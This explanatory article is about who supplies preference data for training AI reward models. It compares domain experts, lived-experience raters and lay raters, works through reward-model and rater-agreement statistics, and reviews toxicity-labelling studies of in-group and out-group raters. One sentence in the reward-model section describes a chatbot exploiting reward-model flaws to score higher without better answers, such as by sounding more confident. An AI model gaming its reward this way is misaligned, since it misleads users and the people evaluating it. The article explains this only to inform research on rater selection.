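# Lived-experience raters and domain experts as sources of preference data

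## Three kinds of rater and how their judgments train a reward model

Developers of AI chatbots collect human judgments of text to train and test their models. Most commonly, a rater reads two answers to the same message and picks the better one. These choices are called preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, and then use the scores to train the chatbot further. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT.

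Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models play a smaller part in maths problems, where a program can check the answer. No program can check advice about a psychiatric drug or a family quarrel, so the advice a chatbot learns to give depends on who judged the responses. Gehrmann also notes that raters' culture and lived experience can change their preferences drastically.

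### The antidepressant message

Suppose a user writes that they stopped taking their antidepressant because it made them numb, and that their sister calls them selfish. The chatbot produces two responses. Response A comforts the user and agrees that the sister is unfair. Response B warns of withdrawal effects, suggests calling the prescriber and offers another explanation for the sister's anger, but doesn't address the numbness.

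A clinician would probably first notice what Response A leaves out. *Stopping antidepressants*, a Royal College of Psychiatrists leaflet for patients, advises people to taper the dose with their prescriber and generally not to stop suddenly. It estimates that between a third and a half of people who take an antidepressant get some degree of withdrawal symptoms, which can include suicidal thoughts, anger and rapidly changing moods. Someone who knows these symptoms may also see the quarrel differently, since the user's temper could be part of the withdrawal.

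Someone who has taken such a drug might be struck that numbness, their whole reason for stopping, is not mentioned. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV*, surveyed 752 patients and 383 doctors in Brazil, Canada and Spain. Of the patients, 39% had stopped their antidepressant or considered stopping because of its emotional side effects; the doctors thought this was true of 18% of the patients they described. 40% of patients agreed that the drug seemed to make them "just not care" about things that should matter, against 17% in the doctors' accounts. That answer also bears on the sister, because not caring can look like selfishness. The real gap may be a good deal smaller, because the survey admitted only patients who reported numbness, while the doctors described different patients, most of whom had not reported any. Two of the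 three authors also worked for Lundbeck, which sells antidepressants.

Not all former patients would object to Response B, either. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) reports that some patients find the numbness alienating, others find it a relief from overwhelming feeling, and the same person can change their mind as treatment goes on. It also reports that clinicians sometimes mistake the numbness for leftover depression and raise the dose.

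A member of the public with neither background has to judge mostly from the text. Response A is warm, while Response B is practical and perhaps a little cold. The rater might well prefer Response A for its warmth, or might notice that it condemns a sister on the basis of one sentence. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest revision September 2026), Lambert warns that preference data often reflect a liking for flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting. Clinicians and patients can have these biases too.

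### Who the raters are

A lived-experience rater judges a text or response based on personal experience of the situation it concerns, such as belonging to the group a comment insults, having had the condition discussed, or having taken the drug. A domain expert, such as a psychiatrist, is selected for professional training, certification or work in the field. Machine-learning papers often use the word "expert" much more loosely. A general lay rater is a member of the public or a crowd worker whom researchers select for neither lived experience nor expertise.

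In medicine, a "lay" person is anyone without medical training, including patients. But many studies that compare professionals with "lay raters" recruited those raters only from the general public, so their results don't show what patients would have preferred. The term "lived experience" can also refer to professionals' experience. *Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models answer questions about the side effects of psychiatric drugs, and the lived experience in its title is that of healthcare providers. Two doctors and a medical student labelled the data.

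The categories also overlap more than the labels in a dataset usually show. About 40% of the Dutch population will have a mental disorder at some point, and *The use of experiential knowledge in the role of a psychiatrist* cites indications that the share is higher among healthcare professionals. A panel of psychiatrists therefore probably includes some who have been patients. Almost a fifth of people in Britain and the United States use an antidepressant each year, so a representative sample of a hundred raters would include nearly twenty who had used one in the past year. Unless researchers ask, they cannot know which of their "lay" or "expert" ratings came from someone who has taken an antidepressant.

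Asking raters about their demographics is a poor substitute for asking directly about their experience. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) treats lived experience as a form of expertise, comparable to a doctor's skill in labelling medical images. This expertise does not always match demographic categories. It cites a study of Twitter images from gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from graduate students of social work, who were trained for the task but had not lived there.

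Fréel, Hajj Assaf and colleagues (2026), all mental-health professionals with lived experience of their own, argue in *Multiple hats, one truth* that experience becomes knowledge others can use only after a person has interpreted it and found a way to communicate it. They also reject the idea that someone who is both clinician and patient holds more valid opinions than someone who is only one of these.

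### Reasons for asking someone

Researchers may want a particular person's judgment because that person knows a fact, can report how a response affects people like them, or has a claim to a say. Studies often don't separate these reasons, but each requires a different way of handling disagreement between raters.

Facts are the plainest case. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports pairs of responses that people without domain expertise could not easily judge. The warning in Response B is similarly hard for them to judge. Evidence can in principle settle who is right about it, but experts may still disagree. *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* cites a 2019 review that put the rate of withdrawal symptoms at 56%, and contests a later review by Henssler and colleagues that estimated 31%. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) replied in *Double counting,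 double standards* that the critics had thrown out the data of 97% of the patients. This dispute alone could lead two well-read psychiatrists to score Response B's warning differently. Knowledge can even cause errors, as in an experiment cited by Díaz and colleagues, where medical experts were more likely than non-experts to report that a text stated a medical relationship when it did not, because they already knew the relationship to be true.

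A pharmacologist cannot look up how a patient would react to a reply, such as whether someone who has felt numb for a year would take Response B as a brush-off. Fréel and colleagues compare the patient to a tenant, who knows what living in a building is like in a way that its architect and engineers do not. But one patient's report is evidence only about that patient, so researchers need enough people to see how reactions vary. Having taken a drug also does not tell someone how often withdrawal occurs in other people. It is also hard to judge what makes one report better than another. Dings and Strijbos (2025), in *Being in a position to know*, list how to evaluate these contributions among the challenges that hold back the inclusion of people with lived experience in mental healthcare.

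People can claim a say in a decision because they bear its consequences. The disability-rights slogan "Nothing About Us Without Us" expresses this claim, which Fréel and colleagues trace through the movements of mental-health service users and people with HIV, who demanded a part in decisions about their own treatment. Predicting people's preferences accurately does not satisfy the claim. Even if a psychiatrist or a language model could predict perfectly which reply former patients would choose, a developer who thinks they are owed a part in the decision would still have to ask them, while one interested only in their reactions could stop.

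Fréel and colleagues propose that authority on each question should move to whoever has the most relevant knowledge. In the example, the clinician would lead on withdrawal and the former patient on the numbness. A general lay rater's opinion seems as good as theirs on whether the sister is unfair.

The user who asked the question is sometimes the best-informed rater. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that users often know their own subject better than hired annotators do, but that a company can't train and monitor users as it can the annotators it hires. It therefore proposes estimating the quality of each user's labels from their history of choices.

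### From comparisons to a reward model

Training starts with a prompt $x$, here the user's message, and two responses to it. The rater usually marks a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only a winner and a loser. Lambert reports that Meta also used the strength for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The label means only that the rater judged one response better than the other. Both may be bad, and the label doesn't include the rater's reason. If a psychiatrist picks Response B because it advises calling the prescriber, and a lay rater picks it because it is fair to the sister, their records are identical.

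Preference labels usually come from human annotators, a prompted language model or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Lambert writes that machine-made labels perform comparably to human ones in academic studies, but that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

To turn winners and losers into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the total. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, gives

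$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so a reward score has no meaning by itself.

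The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number once the model has processed the prompt and the response. At first the numbers are useless. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which for one comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

with $y_c$ for the response the rater chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected. If the model scores the chosen response two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by two points, 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. Minimising the average loss over the whole dataset amounts to finding the scores under which the raters' actual choices were most probable.

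Suppose a hundred raters judge the antidepressant pair and seventy choose Response B. The loss on those hundred records is lowest when the model predicts a 70% chance for B, which means B's score is higher than the other response's by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes training as adjusting predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human labels. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so a split between patients and clinicians affects the score the same way as a split among people who were unsure.

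Developers use the reward model in two main ways. They can have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Either way, the reward model applies what it learned from the raters to answers that none of them saw. Because it only approximates the raters' judgment, a chatbot can learn to exploit its flaws and score higher without giving better answers, for instance by sounding more confident.

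### Agreement between raters

Before training on a set of labels, researchers usually measure inter-rater reliability, or how much raters agree on the same items. The invented scores below, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), are for four replies to the antidepressant message.

| Reply | Mentions the numbness | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Former patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
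| 3 | yes | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | no | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Take the two clinicians first, and count a score of 3 or more as "acceptable". They agree on replies 2, 3 and 4, which is 75% of the set. But some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Clinician 1 accepts half of the replies and Clinician 2 accepts three quarters, so $P_e = 0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can also be negative, which *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, interprets as systematic disagreement.

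Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It compares how much the raters actually disagree, $D_o$, with how much they would disagree if chance alone decided their scores, $D_e$, and the formula is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with numerical scales. If we measure disagreement by squared differences, the clinicians have $D_o = 1$ and $D_e \approx 3.43$, so $\alpha$ is about 0.71. The intraclass correlation (ICC), common in medicine, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or random error. For the clinicians it is 0.73, just under the 0.75 that medical researchers often use as the threshold for strong reliability.

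The ICC has several versions, and the 0.73 is for absolute agreement. A harsh marker who gave every reply one point less than Clinician 1 would also get 0.73 on that version, but would get 1.00 on the consistency version, which ignores constant differences between raters. This harshness is harmless for preference data because it leaves the order of the replies unchanged.

Between Clinician 1 and the former patient, kappa is again 0.5, alpha 0.71 and the ICC 0.73, but the disagreement is of a different kind. Clinician 2's scores differ from Clinician 1's by a point up or down, with no connection to the numbness. If that is random error, averaging more ratings of the same sort will cancel it out. The former patient scores a reply one point higher than Clinician 1 does when it mentions the numbness and one point lower when it doesn't. Four replies are too few to prove a habit, but if a hundred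 former patients did the same over a thousand replies, averaging their scores would only make the pattern clearer. The pattern would also show up in the preference data, because Clinician 1 ties replies 1 and 2, and replies 3 and 4, while the former patient prefers the reply that mentions the numbness in each pair.

Methods that handle random error can fail on systematic disagreement. *PrefMoE* (2026) compared several ways of learning rewards in simulated movement tasks, increasing the pool of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. A method that filters out mistaken labels got notably worse as the pool grew, because the annotators disagreed over what they wanted and not because they made mistakes.

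High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct either. Three clinicians who all overlook the numbness will agree perfectly, and James warns that experts with similar backgrounds can amplify their shared biases. Low agreement may reflect careless work or a hard question. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, the three psychiatry-trained annotators spent about seven minutes on each post, deciding whether it described an adverse drug reaction and of what type. All three agreed on only 48% of the posts. They then discussed the rest until they settled on a single label for each, and the study scored its language models against the resulting labels.

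## Toxicity labels from people inside and outside the targeted group

Websites and AI developers find toxic text with classifiers trained on labels from human raters. In Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments automatically, a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Raters score texts one at a time instead of choosing between two, but the scores can serve as preference data because they rank the texts. In-group raters belong to the group a text is about, and out-group raters do not.

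An early comparison suggested that knowing more about prejudice can lead raters to object to less, so in-group raters may not always object to more than other raters do.

### Early comparisons

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared hate speech labels that feminist and anti-racist activists gave to tweets with labels from amateurs recruited without any selection. The amateurs were more likely to label tweets as racist or sexist. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues describe this as the amateurs "mislabelling" tweets, which assumes that the activists were right. They also cite a later test in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets associated with white users, so experts' labels can carry biases too. Because Waseem chose the activists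 for their expertise and treated feminists and anti-racists as a single group, the result doesn't show how women would label sexism or how Black people would label racism.

In Chicago, violence outreach workers read young people's social media to spot threats and step in before someone gets shot. To help them, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, built a system to flag tweets that show aggression, loss or substance use. They collected 1,851 tweets with pictures from 173 users with gang ties. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, then compared the people who had labelled the tweets. Díaz and colleagues cite the 2019 study as evidence that lived experience is a form of expertise.

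Two of the annotators were African American Chicago residents whom a violence-prevention organisation had picked for their knowledge of local language and gangs. One of them also worked for the organisation. They were mainly lived-experience raters, although the paper calls them "domain experts", and the researchers deliberately gave them no definition of aggression. The other two were master's students in social work, one African American and one white. The students' training included an overview of local gangs that drew on the residents' knowledge, a week of observing twenty of the Twitter users, and 100 practice tweets with feedback.

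The two residents labelled 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, and the two students 2.9% and 4.8%. With each pair's labels merged, the pairs disagreed about aggression on 19% of tweets, and the residents saw aggression in about 95% of those cases. The pairs mostly agreed on loss and substance use. The main exception was pictures containing a joint, where disagreement about substance use rose from 6% to 25%. In those disagreements, the students nearly always applied the label.

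Blandfort and colleagues went through a tenth of the disputed tweets with the residents to find out why they disagreed. Most often, the residents had recognised someone in the picture and knew the person's reputation or gang, or that the person was dead or in prison. They identified a drawing of several faces as a set of murdered local rappers. One resident labelled a picture of a handmade card as loss because prisoners make and send such cards. The residents also knew places, such as a house where people bought drugs, and could read hand signs. "Throwing up" a gang's sign shows that you belong to the gang, while "throwing down" the sign insults it. This knowledge did not always make a tweet look worse. The students thought a raised middle finger was disrespectful, but the residents considered it neutral.

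The hand signs are a good example of systematic disagreement. They appeared in 572 tweets, and the two pairs of annotators disagreed about aggression in 42% of them. But the two students did not disagree with each other over the hand signs, because neither connected the gestures with aggression. Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more annotators like the students would probably not have revealed the problem.

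Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the residents had more to fear from a missed threat, which could get someone they knew killed, while the students may have been wary of confirming a stereotype about Black teenagers. Either concern would change how readily someone calls a tweet aggressive, even if everyone understood the tweet the same way. The residents also worked fast and admitted to some wrong clicks. With only two people in each group, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from being a resident or a student, and the two residents disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of the tweets.

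The way the labels were combined greatly affected how many tweets counted as aggressive. At least one annotator saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority did in only 185. Blandfort and colleagues counted all 457 as aggressive, because outreach workers would look at the flagged tweets anyway and a majority vote might discard important ones.

Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, used local knowledge differently in a related dataset. Social-work researchers labelled the data, while young people from the area explained slang and helped settle disputed labels. The annotators agreed closely on aggression even before disputes were settled (kappa = 0.94). The consultants may have supplied the knowledge that the students in the other project lacked, or the annotators may have shared the same blind spots.

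### Small averages and large gaps

Goyal and colleagues made the comparison with hundreds of Americans aged 18 to 35, whom a contractor recruited into three separate pools: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. The raters judged 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, for a total of 382,500 ratings. They scored toxicity from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic) and also judged whether each comment was an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat.

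All the raters had passed a screening test by matching the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups to avoid teaching raters a "right" answer to them. The screening may still have made the rater pools more alike than the groups they came from.

In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means two pools were equally likely to apply a label, and a ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply it. The last two columns show the share of comments on which the pools' mean scores differed by at least one point.

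| Label | Odds ratio, control to African American pool | Odds ratio, control to LGBTQ pool | Large gaps, African American pool | Large gaps, LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.986 | 0.957 | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Most of the odds ratios indicate tiny effects. If the LGBTQ pool called 25% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean that the control pool called 24.2% toxic. With this many ratings, even such a small difference is statistically significant, though the 0.986 ratio for the African American pool is not. From these averages alone, one might reasonably conclude that it hardly matters who rates toxicity, except perhaps for threats.

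Averages can hide differences that go in opposite directions. If one pool scores a comment −1 and the other scores it 1, and they swap scores on a second comment, their averages are the same even though they disagree about both comments. Goyal and colleagues found large gaps in both directions, in roughly equal numbers. When a commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white, all five African American raters called the comment toxic and none of the control raters did. The split was reversed for a sarcastic comment that a man who shot two police officers would be called mentally ill and not a terrorist because he was white, which all five control raters and no African American raters called toxic. Four of the five control raters also objected to a comment by someone who feared for the gay members of their family, but no LGBTQ rater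 did.

In these cases, the control raters seem to have reacted to an angry tone or a touchy subject, while the in-group raters seem to have considered whose side the writer was on. Where the gaps were large, the control pool also called more comments toxic than the other pools did (7.2% against 4.5% for the African American pool, and 6.6% against 5.3% for the LGBTQ pool). Across all ratings, however, the control pool was, if anything, slightly more lenient.

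Some of these gaps must be due to chance, because a mean of five ratings is not very precise. If raters within a pool typically vary by a point around their mean, two pools with identical views would still differ by a point or more on over a tenth of comments. If they vary by 0.7 of a point, that falls to less than a twentieth. The share of comments on which the groups really differ could therefore be much lower than 12%. Chance would also produce gaps in both directions. Even the unanimous splits are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were picked from the hundred largest gaps. On a comment that divides both pools evenly, all five raters in one pool would disagree with all five in the other by chance about once in 512 times, and there were 25,500 comments.

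Goyal and colleagues stress that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, against about 50% of the comments with no gap. But two thirds of the comments were sampled because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only a little above what a random selection of them would contain. The share among comments with no gap is unusually low, probably because pools match exactly most often when a comment is so bland that everyone calls it harmless.

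Training classifiers is another way to look for real differences between the pools, since random errors in the labels should not cause consistent differences in how the classifiers score comments. Goyal and colleagues trained the language model BERT on each pool's ratings and tested the resulting classifiers on three existing datasets. The results below are AUCs, the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one.

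| Test set | Control pool | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 |

No rater pool produced the best classifier on all three test sets. The one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored highest on two and lowest on the third. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, it beat Perspective API, which scored 0.664 and had far more training data. None of the test sets were labelled by specialised pools like these, so a low score may mean that a classifier is bad at detecting toxicity or that its labels differ from those of the test's raters.

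A further check measured how reliably each classifier gave harmless comments containing an identity word lower toxicity scores than toxic comments without one. The LGBTQ pool's classifier did better than the control pool's for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American pool's classifier did better than the control pool's for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Belonging to one targeted group apparently doesn't make people generally better at recognising prejudice against others. These results come from one classifier per pool, though, so some of the variation could be due to chance in training.

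### Beliefs as well as identity

Group membership explains only part of how a person rates posts for racism. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, therefore asked raters about their beliefs as well as their identity. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were ordinary posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no prejudice.

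Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, with means of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Beliefs had a much closer connection with the ratings:

| Rater's belief or attitude | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as offensive | Correlation with rating them as racist |
|---|---|---|
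| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters, while the difference between Black and white raters accounts for 1 or 2%.

Part of this connection is almost guaranteed by the choice of scale and posts. The scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts asks why there is no white history month. People who agree with that post see little wrong with it and are likely to score high on the scale. But there are enough of these people to change the labels, which matters to anyone hiring raters.

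In a second study, designed to resemble ordinary data collection, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two Black raters, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist, but the associations were weaker, and the raters' own race had no significant association with the ratings. The associations may have been weaker because the researchers had cut each belief scale to a single question, which is a less precise measure.

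The same beliefs had the opposite effect on ratings of other texts. Raters who were more conservative or scored higher for racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic, and conservative and traditionalist raters objected more to swearing. None of these raters can be described simply as "sensitive", because someone can be strict about a dialect and lenient about an insult to the people who speak it. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low. They warn that a classifier can come to reflect some annotators' outlook without anyone having chosen it.

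This complicates the case for in-group raters. Recruiting Black raters changes the mix of beliefs in a pool only indirectly, and raters' stated beliefs would predict their labels better than their race would. However, selecting raters by their beliefs about racism comes close to deciding the labels in advance.

### Missed and amplified harm

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The researchers started with 2,520 machine-written posts about these groups, half of them originally labeled toxic. A language model then wrote a hostile and a benign conversation around each post. Removing the implausible conversations left 6,822 items. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each item from 1 to 5 for toxicity to the targeted group, and scores above 3 counted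 as toxic.

In-group and out-group raters gave different labels to 27.5% of the items. Suvarna and colleagues call it missed harm when out-group raters accept a post that the in-group finds toxic, and amplified harm when they object to a post that the in-group considers benign. Amplified harm was more common overall, particularly for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Adding the surrounding conversation increased missed harm for most groups, but it brought in-group and out-group raters closer to agreement on posts about Asian and Black people.

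Chance is a problem here too, since each side had only three raters per item. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group. If all six raters came from a single population with this level of agreement, two panels of three would still give opposite labels to very roughly a fifth to a quarter of the items, which is not far below 27.5%. But chance would produce missed and amplified harm equally often, so the groups where one clearly outnumbers the other are better evidence than the total.

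These results seem to contradict those of Sap and colleagues, whose Black raters were, if anything, harsher on anti-Black posts than white raters were. The choice of texts may explain the difference. All five posts in that part of their study were prejudiced, so raters had no harmless posts to mislabel. Half of the machine-written posts were meant to be harmless, which gave out-group raters many chances to mistake a mention of the group for an insult.

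The clearest evidence that in-group raters are harsher comes from comments about disability. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism (prejudice against disabled people). Of the 200 comments, 175 were ableist and 25 were not.

| Mean rating | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
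|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of ableist comments | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Toxicity of other comments | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Ableism of ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Ableism of other comments | 2.23 | 2.25 |

Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled raters did, and the other comments almost the same. They therefore distinguished the two kinds of comment more sharply, with a difference in toxicity of 4.5 points, compared with 3.6 for non-disabled raters.

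The way the researchers collected the comments favours this result. They drew 175 of them from posts in which disabled people had called something ableist and from accounts of ableism that disabled people had given in earlier studies, so disabled people had in effect already judged these comments once. The other 25 were mostly easy to judge, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic, or a remark by someone whose heart problem prevents them from wearing a mask. Comments that outsiders find offensive and disabled people don't had little chance of being included, so the study could detect outsiders underrating harm much better than overrating it. It also treated disabled people as a single in-group, although being blind doesn't give a rater lived experience of autism.

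Phutane and colleagues gave the same comments to AI systems from 2024. Three toxicity classifiers, including Perspective API, rated the ableist comments far below the disabled raters, with means between 3.3 and 4.0 in the paper's table. (Its text gives an average of 2.46, which doesn't match.) Four language models did better, with means from 5.32 for Gemini to 6.91 for Llama. The language models had the most trouble with insults phrased as compliments. One comment said autism is a gift because it makes people smart. Disabled raters rated its toxicity at 9.67, and GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. The human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism but the language models did not, which may account for some of the difference.

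The models also sometimes overestimated ableism. One comment explained that the word "midget" is a slur that still hurts people with dwarfism. Disabled raters gave it 1.33 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama gave it 6.0. A filter that used the models' scores could delete posts in which disabled people object to ableism. Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations, and many found them generic or judgmental. Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but one disabled participant thought people who say such things may not realise that someone can need a wheelchair permanently.

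In-group raters were harsher on ableist comments and on posts about Asian people, but more lenient on many posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. The Chicago residents were harsher on hand signs and more lenient on joints. So in-group raters are not simply more sensitive as a general rule. They may instead be better at telling an attack from a joke, a quotation or a complaint about an attack. This fits the disability ratings and the examples that Goyal and colleagues give, but it is harder to prove than greater sensitivity because it requires knowing which posts are really toxic.

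Preference training depends on how raters order texts, and a rater who is equally harsh on every text doesn't change that order. But if two groups disagree about whether a sarcastic remark about racism is worse than a sly remark about black criminals, they order the texts differently, and the reward model's scores will match one group's order or fall somewhere in between.

### What makes a toxicity label correct

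Some labels depend on facts, such as whether a hand sign insults a rival gang or where a prison card comes from. If a resident who knows the fact disagrees with a social-work student who doesn't, the resident is right, just as a psychiatrist can be right about withdrawal symptoms. Once everyone knows the facts, what to call aggression still depends partly on whether a missed threat is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm matters little to an outreach worker, who can read a flagged tweet and ignore it, but it could seriously harm a teenager whose tweets reach the police.

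Toxicity is harder because it is usually defined by its effect on readers. A comment is toxic if it is likely to make "people" leave a discussion, but the definition doesn't specify which people. If it means all readers, the right label is a prediction about a mixed group, and an LGBTQ rater has no special authority over it. If it means the people the comment is about, in-group raters are reporting the reaction that the label is supposed to measure, while out-group raters are guessing at it. *ModelCitizens* used the second meaning. Its raters judged how toxic a post was to a particular community, so a man rating a post about women had to imagine how women would react.

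Raters didn't get the same instructions in every study, which makes the results harder to compare. Sap and colleagues wanted raters' own opinions and deliberately didn't define toxicity. A rater who sees nothing offensive in a racist post and says so has therefore answered accurately. The answer becomes an error only when a developer uses it to predict how Black readers will react. Goyal and colleagues similarly argue that tests of classifiers should show which classifier performs best and according to whom. For this reason, some developers keep each group's labels separate, so that they can record a post as toxic to one group and not to another without treating either label as a mistake.

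Suvarna and colleagues went further and treated the in-group's labels as the correct ones. By that standard, the commercial classifiers of 2025 did badly. Perspective API agreed with the in-group labels on 58.6% of the test posts and OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6%. Since only about 40% of posts in the dataset were toxic, a program that never flagged anything would have scored around 60%. The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels:

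| Training labels | Agreement with in-group labels on 669 test posts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

The in-group labels gave the best result, as expected given that in-group raters also labeled the test posts, but their advantage was surprisingly small. They beat the pooled labels by 0.3 points, or two posts out of 669, which is well within chance. Even the out-group labels produced most of the improvement over the original model. For these posts, pooling did not make the model measurably worse at matching the in-group's view, perhaps because half of the pooled ratings came from in-group raters. An ordinary crowd might include very few of them.

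A small panel may also misrepresent its own group. If 60% of Muslims would find a post toxic, a majority of three randomly chosen Muslim raters would still label it "not toxic" about 35% of the time. Panels can be unrepresentative in other ways too. In *ModelCitizens*, 90% of the Jewish raters were men, and 93% of the female raters were Christian. If in-group raters agree with one another about as much as all the raters did, a second panel of three would match the first on perhaps 75 to 80% of posts. A classifier that matches the first panel on 75% of posts may therefore be nearly as close to the in-group's labels as a second panel would be.

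## How well group membership predicts an individual's rating

Members of a group disagree with one another, so a panel of three can misrepresent its group. This disagreement also limits how well group membership predicts a single rater's ratings, even when the groups' averages clearly differ.

### Significant differences and weak predictions

Suppose two groups of equal size rate a response from 1 to 5. The means are 3.3 in Group A and 3.0 in Group B, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. Each mean lies 0.15 from the overall mean of 3.15, so the variance between the groups is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The variance within them is 1. Group membership therefore explains

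$$\frac{0.0225}{1 + 0.0225} \approx 2.2\%$$

of the variance in ratings. Someone who guesses 3.15 for every rater has a typical error of 1.011 points, and someone who guesses the mean of the rater's own group has a typical error of 1.000. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of Group A gives a higher rating than a random member of Group B about 58% of the time, when a coin flip would give 50%.

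With 100 raters in each group, a gap of 0.3 is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), and with 1,000 in each it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding raters makes us more certain that the means differ, but it doesn't widen the gap. Group membership also predicts a panel's average rating much better than it predicts an individual's rating. The mean rating of five people from Group A exceeds that of five from Group B about 68% of the time, and with panels of 100 this rises to 98%.

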